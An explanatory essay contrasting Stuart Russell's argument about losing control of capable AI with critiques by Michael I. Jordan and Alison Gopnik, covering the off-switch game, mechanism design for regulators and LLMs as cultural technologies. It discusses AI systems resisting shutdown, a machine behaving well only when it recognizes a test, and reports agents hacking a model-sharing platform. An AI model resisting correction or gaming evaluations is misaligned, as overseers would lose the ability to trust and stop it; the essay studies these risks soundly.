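# Michael I. Jordan and Alison Gopnik: Two Berkeley Critics of the AI Risk Argument

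## The Berkeley argument about AI risk and its two critics

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves, and he traces the danger to the way engineers have always built AI. Two of his best-known Berkeley colleagues think this is the wrong place to start. Michael I. Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist, thinks the argument distracts from building sound large-scale systems. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, thinks it misdescribes large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers train an LLM on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then usually train it further on human ratings or on tasks.

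### The people and the center

Russell has worked on AI for more than forty years. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook, which presents the field as the design of rational agents. An agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts to bring about goals. Russell did a great deal to codify the basic design he now attacks.

In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which has its headquarters at Berkeley and branches at Michigan and Cornell. The center aims to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems" that people can still control once those systems approach or exceed human decision-making (CHAI, 2022). On its *About* page, the center says it is worried because people cannot predict the solutions that very capable machines will find, and some of those solutions could do irreversible harm. CHAI's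 sponsors include Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, both of which fund work on catastrophic risk.

Jordan, who disagrees with the argument, is one of the founders of modern machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve with experience. He did much to ground the field in statistics through his work on graphical models (diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another) and on ways of approximating probability calculations too large to do exactly. He is now an emeritus professor at Berkeley and works in Paris at Inria, the French national institute for computer science.

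Gopnik came to AI from the study of children. According to her biography in CHAI's *Our People*, she helped to found research on "theory of mind", the understanding that other people have their own beliefs and desires. She also introduced the idea that probabilistic models could describe how children learn, with a child revising the odds of competing explanations as evidence comes in. Her publication list, *Alison Gopnik Theoretical and Review Papers*, includes a 2017 article on making AI more human and a 2024 review of how causal reasoning develops. This background gives her more authority on how minds learn than on how companies train and deploy software.

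### Russell's argument

The argument begins with the definition of intelligence that Russell told CNN in 2023 had prevailed for most of the field's history: a system is intelligent if its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Someone else supplies those objectives. The user of a navigation app, for example, enters the airport as the destination, and the software works out a route. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat* (2020), Russell traced the habit of taking objectives as given back to Aristotle, who wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends. He finds the same habit in economics, where agents' preferences are already set, in control theory, where the engineer minimizes a given cost function, and in statistics, where the analyst assumes a measure of error.

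People state objectives badly because nobody can write down everything that matters to them, and eight billion people want somewhat different things. Russell's favorite current example is the recommender system, the algorithm that picks what a social media user sees next. He believes, without offering measurements, that these algorithms have learned to make people gradually more predictable, because predictable users are easier to serve. The example illustrates how an algorithm can exploit an objective that leaves out something people care about.

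A weak machine with a badly stated objective is a nuisance that someone can switch off, but Russell expects a capable one to resist. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) sets out the reasoning. It draws on an argument that goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. Some people had argued that a machine would have no such reason unless a programmer built in an instinct for self-preservation. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Even a machine indifferent to its own survival would have grounds to stop people from using its off switch if being off meant failing at its task.

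His remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. The machine's purpose should be to help people get what they want, and it should start out not knowing what that is.

Russell told CNN that questions about consciousness are irrelevant to whether AI systems threaten humanity, and the argument supports him, since no part of it requires a machine with a mind. The claims about fixed and misstated objectives are about what designers do, and they apply even to a thermostat. Resistance to correction, however, requires a system that pursues its goal effectively enough to foresee interference and get around the people interfering. The remedy also requires inference, since a machine must work out what people want before it can sensibly defer to their wishes.

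The damage such a system could do depends on how capable it is. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a proposed machine that matches or surpasses people across all or most mental tasks. Superintelligence is a proposed machine far more capable than any human at nearly all of them. The podcast episode *Will AI Be Humanity's Last Act?* from California magazine discusses Russell's old warning that AGI would be "the biggest event in human history" and perhaps the last.

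LLMs don't fit the argument well. They are first trained to predict the next word, which is hardly a goal in the world that a machine might defend against its owners. They are then trained by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error in which actions that earn a reward become more likely. When the reward comes from human ratings, Russell compares it to telling a dog "Good dog!" or "Bad dog!". His case that LLMs could have goals relies on a conjecture that, because the people who wrote the training text had purposes, a system that learns to imitate them may well end up with similar ones. In 2023 he said that nobody knew whether this had happened. He also called himself "mostly skeptical" of LLMs as a route to real intelligence and thought of them as one piece of a jigsaw puzzle. Gopnik's objection is strongest against this part of his case, which he held with some caution, at least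 in 2023.

### The off-switch game

CHAI calls its alternative design the assistance game. A person and a machine play together, and the person's preferences determine the score for both. Only the person knows those preferences, so the machine has to learn about them from what the person does. Hadfield-Menell and his advisers described the general model in 2016 and called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The off-switch game is its simplest interesting case.

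The machine moves first and has three options. It can take an action without consulting the person, switch itself off for a score of zero, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the machine thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, while the person knows which. The three options then have these average values:

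- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is the machine's best option because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The machine gains 4 over its next best option, measured by the person's benefit, which is the only thing it is trying to increase. It therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone without being forced to.

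In general, write *U* for what the action is worth to the person and π(*U*) for the probability that the person lets it proceed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the incentive to defer as

Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E means the average over the machine's beliefs. The first term is the value of asking, and the second is the best the machine can do without asking. If the person always judges correctly, Δ comes out as the smaller of two amounts: the expected harm that the switch prevents (0.4 × 10 = 4) and the expected benefit that the machine would throw away by shutting itself down (0.6 × 10 = 6). Economists know the same reasoning as the value of information. A free and reliable answer to a question you care about can never make your decision worse.

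An ordinary AI system has no such incentive because, under standard theory, it can ignore uncertainty about its objective. It can replace all the possible objectives with their average and behave exactly as before. This shortcut assumes the machine can learn nothing more about the objective. It fails when a person reaches for the off switch, because that is new evidence. But the machine has to treat it as evidence. If it regards the press as a random event, like a lightning strike, it gains nothing by waiting.

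The gain also shrinks as the machine grows surer of itself. Keeping the payoffs at +10 and −10 and changing only the machine's confidence gives:

| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

At certainty the machine is merely indifferent, and any cost of waiting would tip it into acting alone.

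All of these figures assume that the person judges correctly. Suppose instead that the person is right only with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad. In the original example, deferring is then worth 10*q* − 4, which beats the 2 from acting only if *q* is above 0.6. More generally, with these payoffs, a machine that leans towards acting gains by deferring only if the person's accuracy exceeds its own confidence, so a machine that is 99 percent sure will defer only to someone who is right more than 99 percent of the time.

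Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized the problem and did not see it as simply a defect. They gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and said it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch. They modeled a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, and found that the machine still defers if it is uncertain enough and the person chooses well enough. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any pattern of belief and human error, on the grounds that the original assumptions about both were "typically not realistic".

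The difficult case for Russell is a machine that has watched people for years and become confident, rightly or wrongly, about what they want. The 2016 paper gives a partial answer, which is that a person may know some fact about the situation that the machine lacks, so even a machine with perfect knowledge of human preferences could have reason to listen. That helps only if the machine allows for its own ignorance. The game shows that a machine with the right kind of doubt would have reason to leave its switch alone, but it doesn't show how to give a real system that doubt and keep it there. Russell told CNN in 2023 that work along these lines had "moved ahead quite slowly". He thought it would mean redeveloping the field's theory and algorithms on a new foundation, and then competing in the market with products built on the old one.

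### Russell in 2026, and where the critics part from him

Lately Russell has talked more about governments than about game theory. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he accused them of letting private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*. He believes the heads of the main AI companies would like to disarm but cannot do it alone, because rivals would overtake them and investors would remove them. By June he was warning that humanity is losing control of AI, according to the German news report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026).

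But Russell thinks a relatively straightforward change of approach would keep most of the benefits and reduce the risk, according to Air Mail's summary of his view in August. The announcement of his talk *AI: What's To Be Done?*, at UC Berkeley Tech Policy Week, cites Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would eventually escape human control. It says Russell thinks Turing was right to worry but wrong to think doom inevitable. The warning about companies is a claim about competition and incentives, so the off-switch mathematics does not bear on it. That claim is closer to the subjects Jordan works on than to the theory of rational agents.

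Russell has publicly debated existential risk with several people, including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in a debate the center announced in *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). There appears to be no record of a formal debate between him and Jordan or Gopnik. He and Gopnik wrote for the same anthology of essays on AI, and both appeared in a podcast episode about it. CHAI lists Gopnik as an affiliate but does not list Jordan as either faculty or an affiliate. Gopnik's affiliation proves little about her opinions, and some entries on the affiliate page are years out of date. Any comparison of the three therefore has to rest on their published positions, and readers must infer how each would answer the others.

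Neither critic says that AI is harmless. Jordan's 2018 essay on AI opens with a flaw in prenatal screening that, by his estimate, led to needless deaths. At a gathering described by the Templeton Foundation, Gopnik asked for less mythmaking about AI and more rigorous questions about culture, creativity and governance. Russell, too, worries about many harms that don't require superintelligence, including discriminatory résumé filters, automated blackmail, and people losing the incentive to learn.

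They disagree about which harms should come first and which description of the technology should guide the response. Russell starts from a machine pursuing the wrong objective. Gopnik starts from the tools people have used to pass on what others know, which she calls "cultural technologies," and counts LLMs as the newest of them. Cosma Shalizi credits her with the idea in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). Jordan focuses on getting the whole system around a program right, including the people who supply its data and live with its decisions.

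## Jordan's case from engineering history and economics

Jordan's interest in whole systems comes partly from a hospital visit, which he described at the start of "Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet", an essay posted on Medium in April 2018 and republished in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2019. About fourteen years before he wrote it, a geneticist noticed white spots near the heart of the fetus during his pregnant wife's ultrasound. She said they were markers for Down syndrome and put the risk at 1 in 20. An amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb with a needle, would settle the question, but it had about a 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus.

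Jordan traced the 1 in 20 figure to a British study from a decade before, which had used a scanner that produced images with fewer pixels. He concluded that the newer machine was picking up spots the old one would have missed, and that they were probably noise. When he told the geneticist, she said this explained why diagnoses had gone up after the new machine arrived. The couple declined the test and had a healthy daughter.

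The birth of a healthy daughter proves little, since even at a risk of 1 in 20 most such babies would not have had the syndrome. The geneticist's remark is better evidence, because it links the rise in diagnoses to the change of machine. Jordan's claim that babies died needlessly rests on his own rough calculation. About one fetus would die for every 300 unnecessary tests, but he had no count of the women who took the test because of the spots. A single anecdote can show how such an error happens, but it can't establish how common these errors are.

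Nobody in the story did anything obviously wrong. The study may well have been sound, the new scanner was sharper than the old one, and the geneticist passed on the number she had. The problem was that nobody checked whether a number from one time and place still applied in another. Jordan thinks society is building many systems with this weakness in medicine, finance, transport and commerce, much as people built bridges, some of which fell down, before there was a science of civil engineering.

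### The artificial chemist

Jordan thinks the label "AI" obscures the differences between three projects. Human-imitative AI, as he calls it, aims to build a machine that thinks as a human does, which was the goal of the researchers who coined the term "AI" in the 1950s. Intelligence augmentation uses computation to extend what people can do, as a search engine extends memory. Intelligent infrastructure is a network of data, computation and physical things, such as a hospital system or a city's traffic system, that supports human life on a large scale.

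Jordan argued that success at imitating humans is neither sufficient nor necessary for augmentation or infrastructure. It isn't sufficient because even if cars drove as well as people, someone would still have to design the traffic system. He expected automated road transport to resemble air traffic control more than today's crowd of inattentive drivers. It isn't necessary because other branches of engineering managed without it, as when chemical engineers designed factories without first building an artificial chemist to do it for them.

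The history supports Jordan's claim that imitating human intelligence isn't necessary. It is weaker evidence that imitation would be a poor route, because nobody in the early days of chemical engineering could have built an artificial chemist, so there is no record of anyone trying and failing. The analogy is also advice about what to build, and has no bearing on what would happen if companies built the artificial chemist anyway, as several are now trying to do.

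In 2018 Jordan thought they were a long way off. He listed four problems that people had forgotten in the excitement over AI: bringing meaning and reasoning into systems that process language, inferring and representing causes, representing uncertainty in a form computers can handle, and building systems that form and pursue long-term goals. He expected that for the foreseeable future computers would not match people at abstract reasoning about real situations. Driverless taxis and AI-written proofs have since tested that forecast. The last problem matters most for the dispute with Russell, who worries about exactly such systems. Jordan treated building them as a standard aim of the field that researchers had yet to reach.

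### Markets as a second model of intelligence

The journal published eleven commentaries on the essay, and most accepted its framing. In *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article* (2019), for example, the computer scientist Barbara Grosz agreed that people had lost sight of the richness of human intelligence and that the field needed an engineering discipline. Brendan McCord, who had worked on AI strategy at the US Defense Department, and Andrew Lo, a finance economist at MIT, objected to setting human-imitative AI aside. Lo argued that designers of financial systems need good models of how people actually behave, including their panics and mistakes, which would make imitating humans useful even to someone who cares only about infrastructure.

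Jordan answered in a rejoinder, "Dr. AI or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Economics", which Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019) identified as the piece economists would most want to read. He welcomed the disagreement and said that far-out science fiction can help people think about long-term consequences, but that he wanted to return to the current century. His main proposal was that a market, like the human brain, can be a model of intelligence. Buyers and sellers each know little beyond their own needs, yet a city gets its food every morning with nobody in charge of the whole operation.

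Jordan later gave an example of how a group can call for different behavior from an individual. Suppose thirty mice can look for food in two places, with 60 pieces on the left and 30 on the right. A mouse on its own should always go left. If all thirty go left, each gets two pieces and the food on the right is wasted. If twenty go left and ten go right, each gets three, and no mouse would do better by switching. Real mice tend to split their visits in about this ratio even when tested alone, which looks irrational but could make sense if they evolved to forage alongside other mice. The explanation draws on work that Lo published with Thomas Brennan in 2011. Jordan calls it appealing, which seems fair, though an evolutionary explanation like this is hard to check.

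By 2021 his complaint about AI had become more political. In *How AI Fails Us*, he, Divya Siddarth, the economist Daron Acemoglu and others criticized the vision of autonomous machines that outperform people. They called it unproductive, and dangerous because it would concentrate power and decisions in an engineering elite. They wanted funders to back tools for cooperation, with Wikipedia as one model. Jordan returned to the theme in a talk whose abstract appears in New Savanna's *Michael Jordan* (2023). He argued that AI researchers locate intelligence in a single agent, and so often design naively when they put their systems among people.

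*A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025) is Jordan's fullest statement of his argument. He applies it to LLMs, which look like the best evidence against it because they seem so much like a single mind. He argues that anyone who uses an LLM is dealing indirectly with the vast number of people whose words went into it. Where those people agree, the model can turn the agreement into useful abstractions, which strengthens the illusion of a person. He thinks comparing an LLM to a culture is just as valid as comparing it to a person, a view close to Gopnik's.

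If a model is built from people's contributions, it matters whether those people have a reason to keep contributing. Jordan wants designers to treat such incentives as part of the system from the start. His main example is a market for recorded music that connects musicians, listeners and brands. When a brand uses a song, the musician gets paid immediately, and other brands can see how the audience reacted. The company United Masters is built on this design and has signed more than 1.5 million musicians. Jordan discloses that he sits on its board and advised on the design. The number of musicians shows that the service attracts people, but he gives no figures comparing their earnings with those of musicians who rely on streaming.

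### Why a statistical test is not enough

Jordan's main tool is mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce it. His best worked example concerns a regulator and comes from *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022), whose main case is drugs. Jordan's 2025 paper applies the idea to an agency that decides which self-driving vehicles may go on sale.

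Suppose a company must spend $10 million on a trial. The trial passes 80 percent of good products and, by chance, 5 percent of bad ones. The company knows whether its product is good and the regulator doesn't. Whether a company with a bad product should bother to apply depends on how much approval is worth:

| Profit if approved | Average gain from a bad product | Average gain from a good product |
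|---|---|---|
| $100 million | −$5 million | $70 million |
| $200 million | 0 | $150 million |
| $1 billion | $40 million | $790 million |

If approval is worth $100 million, makers of bad products don't apply, and everything the regulator approves is good. At $200 million they would break even by applying. At $1 billion many apply, because a 5 percent chance of $1 billion is worth $50 million, five times the cost of trying. If there are then twenty bad products for every good one, 56 percent of approved products will be bad, even though the test is as accurate as before.

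The repair is to tie the payoff to the strength of the evidence. An e-value is a score calculated from the trial data that is never negative and that averages at most 1 if the product is bad. Large scores are therefore evidence that the product is good. Write *C* for the entry cost and *E* for the e-value, and let the regulator limit the company's profit to *C* × *E*. A company with a bad product then has an average gain of at most

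*C* × 1 − *C* = 0.

A company that knows its product is bad can no longer expect to profit from bluffing, however large the market.

The regulator could apply this in many ways. It could keep the 5 percent test and cap profits at $200 million. A pass then scores 20 and a fail scores 0, so a bad product averages 0.05 × 20 = 1. Or it could allow the full $1 billion and tighten the test so that only 1 percent of bad products pass, with a score of 100 for a pass. If results follow a bell curve, the tighter test would turn away about 44 percent of good products instead of 20 percent. The regulator could also offer both deals and let each company pick. A company with a good product and a billion-dollar market would take the stricter test, since it would gain about $550 million on average, compared with $150 million under the cap.

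Bates and colleagues proved that these are the only contracts that never reward a company for a product it knows to be bad. Every payoff in such a contract is at most the entry cost times an e-value. They also proved that these contracts give the best worst-case result for a regulator who has no idea how many applicants are bluffing.

They then looked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), using simplified versions of its rules and assuming that trials cost $50 million. If the agency requires two successful trials, a company that submits a placebo loses $49 million on average when approval is worth $1 billion. It gains $13 million on average when approval is worth $100 billion, as with a rare blockbuster drug. If one success in two trials is enough, the company gains $444 million on average when approval is worth $10 billion. The FDA rarely accepts this, but it approved the Alzheimer's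 drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another failed. The agency can't cap profits, so in practice it would have to apply the theory by setting a stricter test.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the idea to trials that run in stages, where a company may stop whenever it likes. For example, if entry costs $10 million, a regulator could allow $50 million of profit when the running score first reaches 10, and another $250 million when it reaches 50. A bad product has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10 and a 1 in 50 chance of reaching 50, so each payment is worth at most $5 million on average. Together they are worth no more than the entry cost, so bluffing still doesn't pay. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, checked a related model against public data on drug approvals.

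The guarantee covers only companies that know their product is bad. Companies that sincerely believe in a bad product will still apply, and some will pass. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) gives an upper limit on the share of approvals that are mistaken and proves that no tighter limit is possible without further assumptions about the applicants. Ramdas and Wang, in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), also assume that early sales depend on the regulator's decision and not on whether the drug works.

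### Jordan's interviews in 2026

Jordan's public comments grew sharper during 2026. In May he called AGI "a PR term" in *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026), an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. The host asked him about Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who also warns of extinction. Jordan called their picture science fiction and said it was hurting people in their twenties, who hear that AI will either kill everyone or leave them nothing to do. He worried more about the balance between labor and capital than about machines deciding to take over.

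He went further about the idea that engineers could copy artificial brains and fuse what they learn, saying it wasn't worth thinking about, "whether it's even true or not." This is the weakest thing he has said on the subject. Ignoring the idea could be a disaster if it is true, so one can't decide whether to think about it without asking whether it is true. His only evidence that the warnings discourage young people was his own impression, though he has taught a great many of them.

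By October, OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a young Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon had resigned with a warning about existential risk. Jordan gave an interview to the French newspaper *Libération*, which Cerf (2026) published as *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. Asked whether superintelligence was an absurd concept, he said it was "not absurd" but a science-fiction term. He didn't mind people discussing it, but he thought it became very harmful to technology, young people and countries when it was the dominant discourse. He blamed the hacking on bad engineering and said that chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get.

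Unlike those arguments, which can be checked, Jordan's remarks about young lab staff concern their character and motives. He described many of them as naive 25-year-olds from the humanities who resign to feel virtuous once they have their stock options. He gave no evidence of what any of them believed, and the description doesn't fit Russell, who wrote the field's textbook. A warning can also be correct whatever the motives of the person giving it, just as Jordan's seat on the United Masters board doesn't make its market a bad design.

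In *Michael I. Jordan on AI's Knowledge Problem*, the November episode of Scaling Theory, a podcast on technology and economics, Jordan complained that language models have no error bars and sound equally sure of everything, and that nobody tracks how old their data is, the same problem as in his ultrasound example. His group had found a similar fault in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as he explained in the May interview. When they used its predictions to test for a link between two properties of proteins, they got a very precise answer that was far from the true value. They corrected it by adding a small amount of laboratory data. He also argued that AI summaries have weakened people's incentive to write Wikipedia, one of the sources the models learn from.

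### Would better markets keep machines under control?

Jordan and Russell agree that nobody can write down everything people want. Russell's answer is the assistance game, in which a machine learns a person's preferences from their behavior. Jordan doubts that any company could gather enough data for this. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that much of what people want, such as something that might catch their eye at a market stall in Copenhagen, depends on the moment. He wants systems in which people express their preferences by choosing, rather than a "God figure" designing a human value function from above. Friedrich Hayek made much the same case against central planning in 1945.

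Jordan's objection is a good one against a machine that claims to know what everyone wants. But Russell's machine is supposed to remain unsure and to ask, and a person who reaches for the off switch is expressing a preference in the moment, as Jordan would like. Jordan's argument is stronger when many people want different things, because the off-switch game involves only one person, whereas prices settle conflicts among millions. But markets give more weight to people with more money, and people's choices can harm them. Jordan himself thinks Facebook has damaged many teenagers.

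Jordan's point about missing knowledge also supports Russell's argument more than Jordan seems to notice. If no company can learn what people want, then any fixed objective a company gives a powerful machine will leave out things that matter, which is Russell's first premise. And a machine could overpower people even if it lacked information about what they want, just as generals have conquered countries they barely understood.

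Russell also answers the charge of distraction. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he asks what people would do if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would call it too soon to start work. He also points out that civil engineers don't treat keeping bridges up and building them as separate specialties. On that view, controlling AI is part of the engineering discipline Jordan has been asking for. The reply works if the danger is real enough to plan for, which Jordan denies. Jordan can still fairly object that it doesn't show how to divide money and attention between that danger and faulty medical statistics.

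The markets Jordan wants would help, though, with the competition between companies that Russell now stresses. A company that expects $100 billion from a new system and spends $50 million on testing has a strong incentive to gamble on a lenient regulator. By the formula of Bates and colleagues, the test should pass an unsafe system at most once in 2,000 tries. If the test can't be that strict, the regulator should charge more for entry or cap the reward. These rules would improve on letting each company decide for itself, and Russell's theory of rational agents doesn't provide them.

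The loss-of-control argument would survive. Rules about payment restrain those who need to be paid and can't break the rules, but Russell fears a machine that could achieve its goals without trading. The regulator's contract also assumes that no hidden action affects the outcome of the trial, as Bates and colleagues acknowledge. A machine that behaved well only when it recognized a test would violate that assumption, and its score would not be evidence of how it behaves in use. An agency can withdraw a bad drug that it approved by mistake, but the machine in Russell's argument might prevent anyone from withdrawing it.

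## Gopnik's case that language models are cultural technologies

Gopnik doubts that anyone is close to building a machine that would stop people from taking it out of use. She thinks an LLM is no more likely to fight its owners than a library is, because both are ways for people to learn what other people know.

Gopnik was already making this argument in 2022, in *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence*, a column for the Association for Psychological Science. It opens with a four-year-old on the Berkeley campus who wondered why there was a clock at the top of the tower. He decided that someone had put it there so that children couldn't reach and break it. The answer is almost certainly wrong, but it makes sense, and no adult would have come up with it.

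Shalizi, a statistician, began calling Gopnik's view "Gopnikism" in late 2022 or early 2023. In March 2025 he and Gopnik set it out in *Science* with the political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist James Evans. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* argues that the whole debate about LLMs as intelligent agents rests on a mistake. Shalizi defines a cultural technology as one that changes how people pass on what they know, which includes writing and print but not the steam engine, although it changed culture a great deal.

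### How a model uses other people's writing

When someone types a prompt, an LLM answers with a sample of the text that would probably come next. The exact prompt may never have appeared in the training text, so the model treats similar passages alike and draws on all of them. Statisticians call this smoothing. Shalizi points out that it lets a model respond sensibly to a question nobody has asked before. Smoothing also loses detail, because treating two passages alike means ignoring their differences.

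Farrell and colleagues say that someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's drafts. The applicant can then ask the chatbot to make the letter plainer or more flowery, which no library catalog could do. The result will capture what such letters have in common and will tend to leave out whatever made any one of them unusual.

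The article calls summaries like this "lossy", meaning that nobody can recover the original from them. Prices are lossy too. A buyer who sees the price of copper rise can use less of it without knowing that a mine has closed. Official statistics and bureaucratic categories work the same way, which is why the article calls LLMs social as well as cultural technologies.

Summaries can leave out important details. In *AI as social technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) give the example of nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that people could trade it without inspecting it. Suppose the top grade required 90 percent sound kernels. A grain elevator could buy wheat with 82 percent at the lower grade's price, mix it with an equal amount of wheat with 98 percent, and sell it all as top grade. The farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how. Farrell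 and Shalizi expect similar trouble with AI, because engineers train models to do well on average even if they do worse on rare cases, and a model's output may not show when a case is rare.

### What an agent would need

According to Farrell and colleagues, people and other animals can perceive a changing world and act on it, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and then come up with new goals. Cultural technologies depend on these abilities, since someone has to make discoveries before they can be passed on.

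This is a stricter standard than Russell's, which doesn't require new goals. A chess program never forms a new goal, but it pursues the one it has very well.

Farrell and colleagues say that LLMs are fundamentally different from agents and that more data and computing power won't change this. As an example, they say that LLMs make things up because they have no conception of truth and falsity. But the economist Tyler Cowen told Gopnik on his podcast, Conversations with Tyler, that these errors were falling fast (*Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, 2025). Gopnik could reply that a library can also become more accurate without becoming an agent, but if that is right, the errors were never good evidence that LLMs aren't agents.

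The article concedes that an artificial system could in principle have the abilities it lists, since human brains have them, but says that existing attempts, in robotics for example, are very far from succeeding. According to the Templeton Foundation, Gopnik said she would revise her view if a system could explore the outside world by itself and change what it thought as a result.

Gopnik doesn't think that calling LLMs cultural technologies makes them less important. As she told Cowen, a kitten is a genuinely intelligent agent, but a new kitten won't change the world much. Print is a cultural technology, and it changed the world a great deal.

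### The golem, the soup and the digital child

Gopnik thinks the fear of superintelligence comes from a very old story in which a rabbi in Prague brings a clay figure called a golem to life and it runs out of control. In the modern version, she told the Templeton audience, the golem is "a smarter nerd than the smart nerds in Silicon Valley" and therefore takes over the world.

She prefers the story of stone soup, which she told in *What if AI is not actually intelligent?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Inner Cosmos. Visitors to a village offer to make soup from stones. They say it would be even better with a carrot and an onion, and a villager fetches some. Others bring barley, buttermilk and a chicken, and everyone marvels at the good soup the stones have made. In Gopnik's version, the visitors are technology executives who promise to make AGI from a few algorithms. The villagers supply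 their writing and pictures, then rate the answers, then work out how to ask questions that get sensible replies.

The soup story is fair about who deserves credit, but we learn little from it about what LLMs can do. People also learn most of what they know from others, and Gopnik regards this as humanity's great gift. So something can depend on other people's knowledge and still be an agent. Her case has to rest on the claim that LLMs can't discover things for themselves.

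Gopnik was using both stories by 2024, when she gave an invited talk called *The Golem vs. Stone Soup* at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In July 2026 she added a third, about a digital child, in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, an essay for a Microsoft AI magazine. Her research gives some idea of how a machine might learn like a child. Engineers usually reward a reinforcement learning system for a high score. Gopnik and her colleagues have been asking what would happen if they rewarded it for gaining information, working out causes, or becoming more effective. It would then learn more like her two-year-old son did when he banged a spoon and turned over a whole avocado, getting very little of it into his mouth. Such a machine would also be closer to the kind of agent Russell worries about.

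Gopnik also rejects the idea of general intelligence. She told Cowen that different abilities trade off against each other, above all exploring the world and using what one already knows. Young children take surprising evidence more seriously than adults do, which helps them with problems that have unusual answers, but she thinks it would probably hurt them on an IQ test. If she is right, it makes little sense to picture a machine moving up a single scale of intelligence past humans.

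But Russell's argument doesn't depend on a single scale, because a machine that was better than people at each important ability would worry him just as much. The trade-off may also be less of a problem for computers than for brains, because a company can run some copies of a model to explore and others to exploit what the first ones find. Gopnik says science already benefits from a similar mix, with some researchers sticking to established theories and others following new evidence.

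Gopnik's current project is about caregiving, which she says researchers have badly neglected. It doesn't appear in GDP, even though many people would call it the most important thing in their lives. A caregiver gives resources to someone who lacks them, so that this person can pursue their own goals. Gopnik was talking about families, but the description also fits the machine in Russell's assistance game. She adds that good care makes children more different from one another, because a protected child can safely try things. If Russell is right that recommender systems make people more predictable, they fail that standard of care.

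### Which harms come first

Gopnik and her coauthors also use the comparison with older technologies to decide which dangers to put first. Cheap printing spread the ideas of the Enlightenment, but Gopnik said on Inner Cosmos that most French pamphlets of the time were libel, lies and soft-core pornography. Markets and bureaucracies put clerks and typists out of work, and Farrell and colleagues think LLMs may do the same to knowledge workers. They also worry that models that do best on common cases will make culture more uniform. But they suggest that models with different perspectives could debate one another and find combinations nobody had thought of.

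Gopnik and her coauthors also see a conflict over money. Writers and publishers need each other, but publishers want cheap writing and writers want cheap distribution. They think LLMs make this conflict worse because a few companies own systems that can process nearly everything at once. Jordan also sees an LLM as the work of the many people who wrote its text, and he has a similar worry about the people who write Wikipedia.

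Gopnik puts more weight on legislation than Jordan, whose remedy is a market that pays contributors. According to the Templeton Foundation, she wants creators to share in the profits, clear liability for misinformation, and limits on the power of the few companies that control the technology. She pointed out that anyone opening a hot-dog stand has to follow many regulations. The precedents in the *Science* article include editors, peer review and libel law for print, and deposit insurance for banks. These remedies are compatible with Jordan's, and none of them depends on whether LLMs have minds.

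Farrell and Shalizi describe a less obvious danger. China's leaders have long judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth, and the officials have learned to manipulate the figures. If the leaders turn to reports written by LLMs, officials can write documents that lead the model to describe them favorably. The leaders might then know less than before while feeling better informed.

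### Are LLMs more like librarians?

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine whether an LLM is more like a library, which supplies facts without knowing them, or a librarian, who also knows them. They begin by defending Gopnik. A photocopy of the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" has a meaning because a person wrote the original. But LLMs produce sentences that nobody has written before, so it isn't obvious where those could get their meaning.

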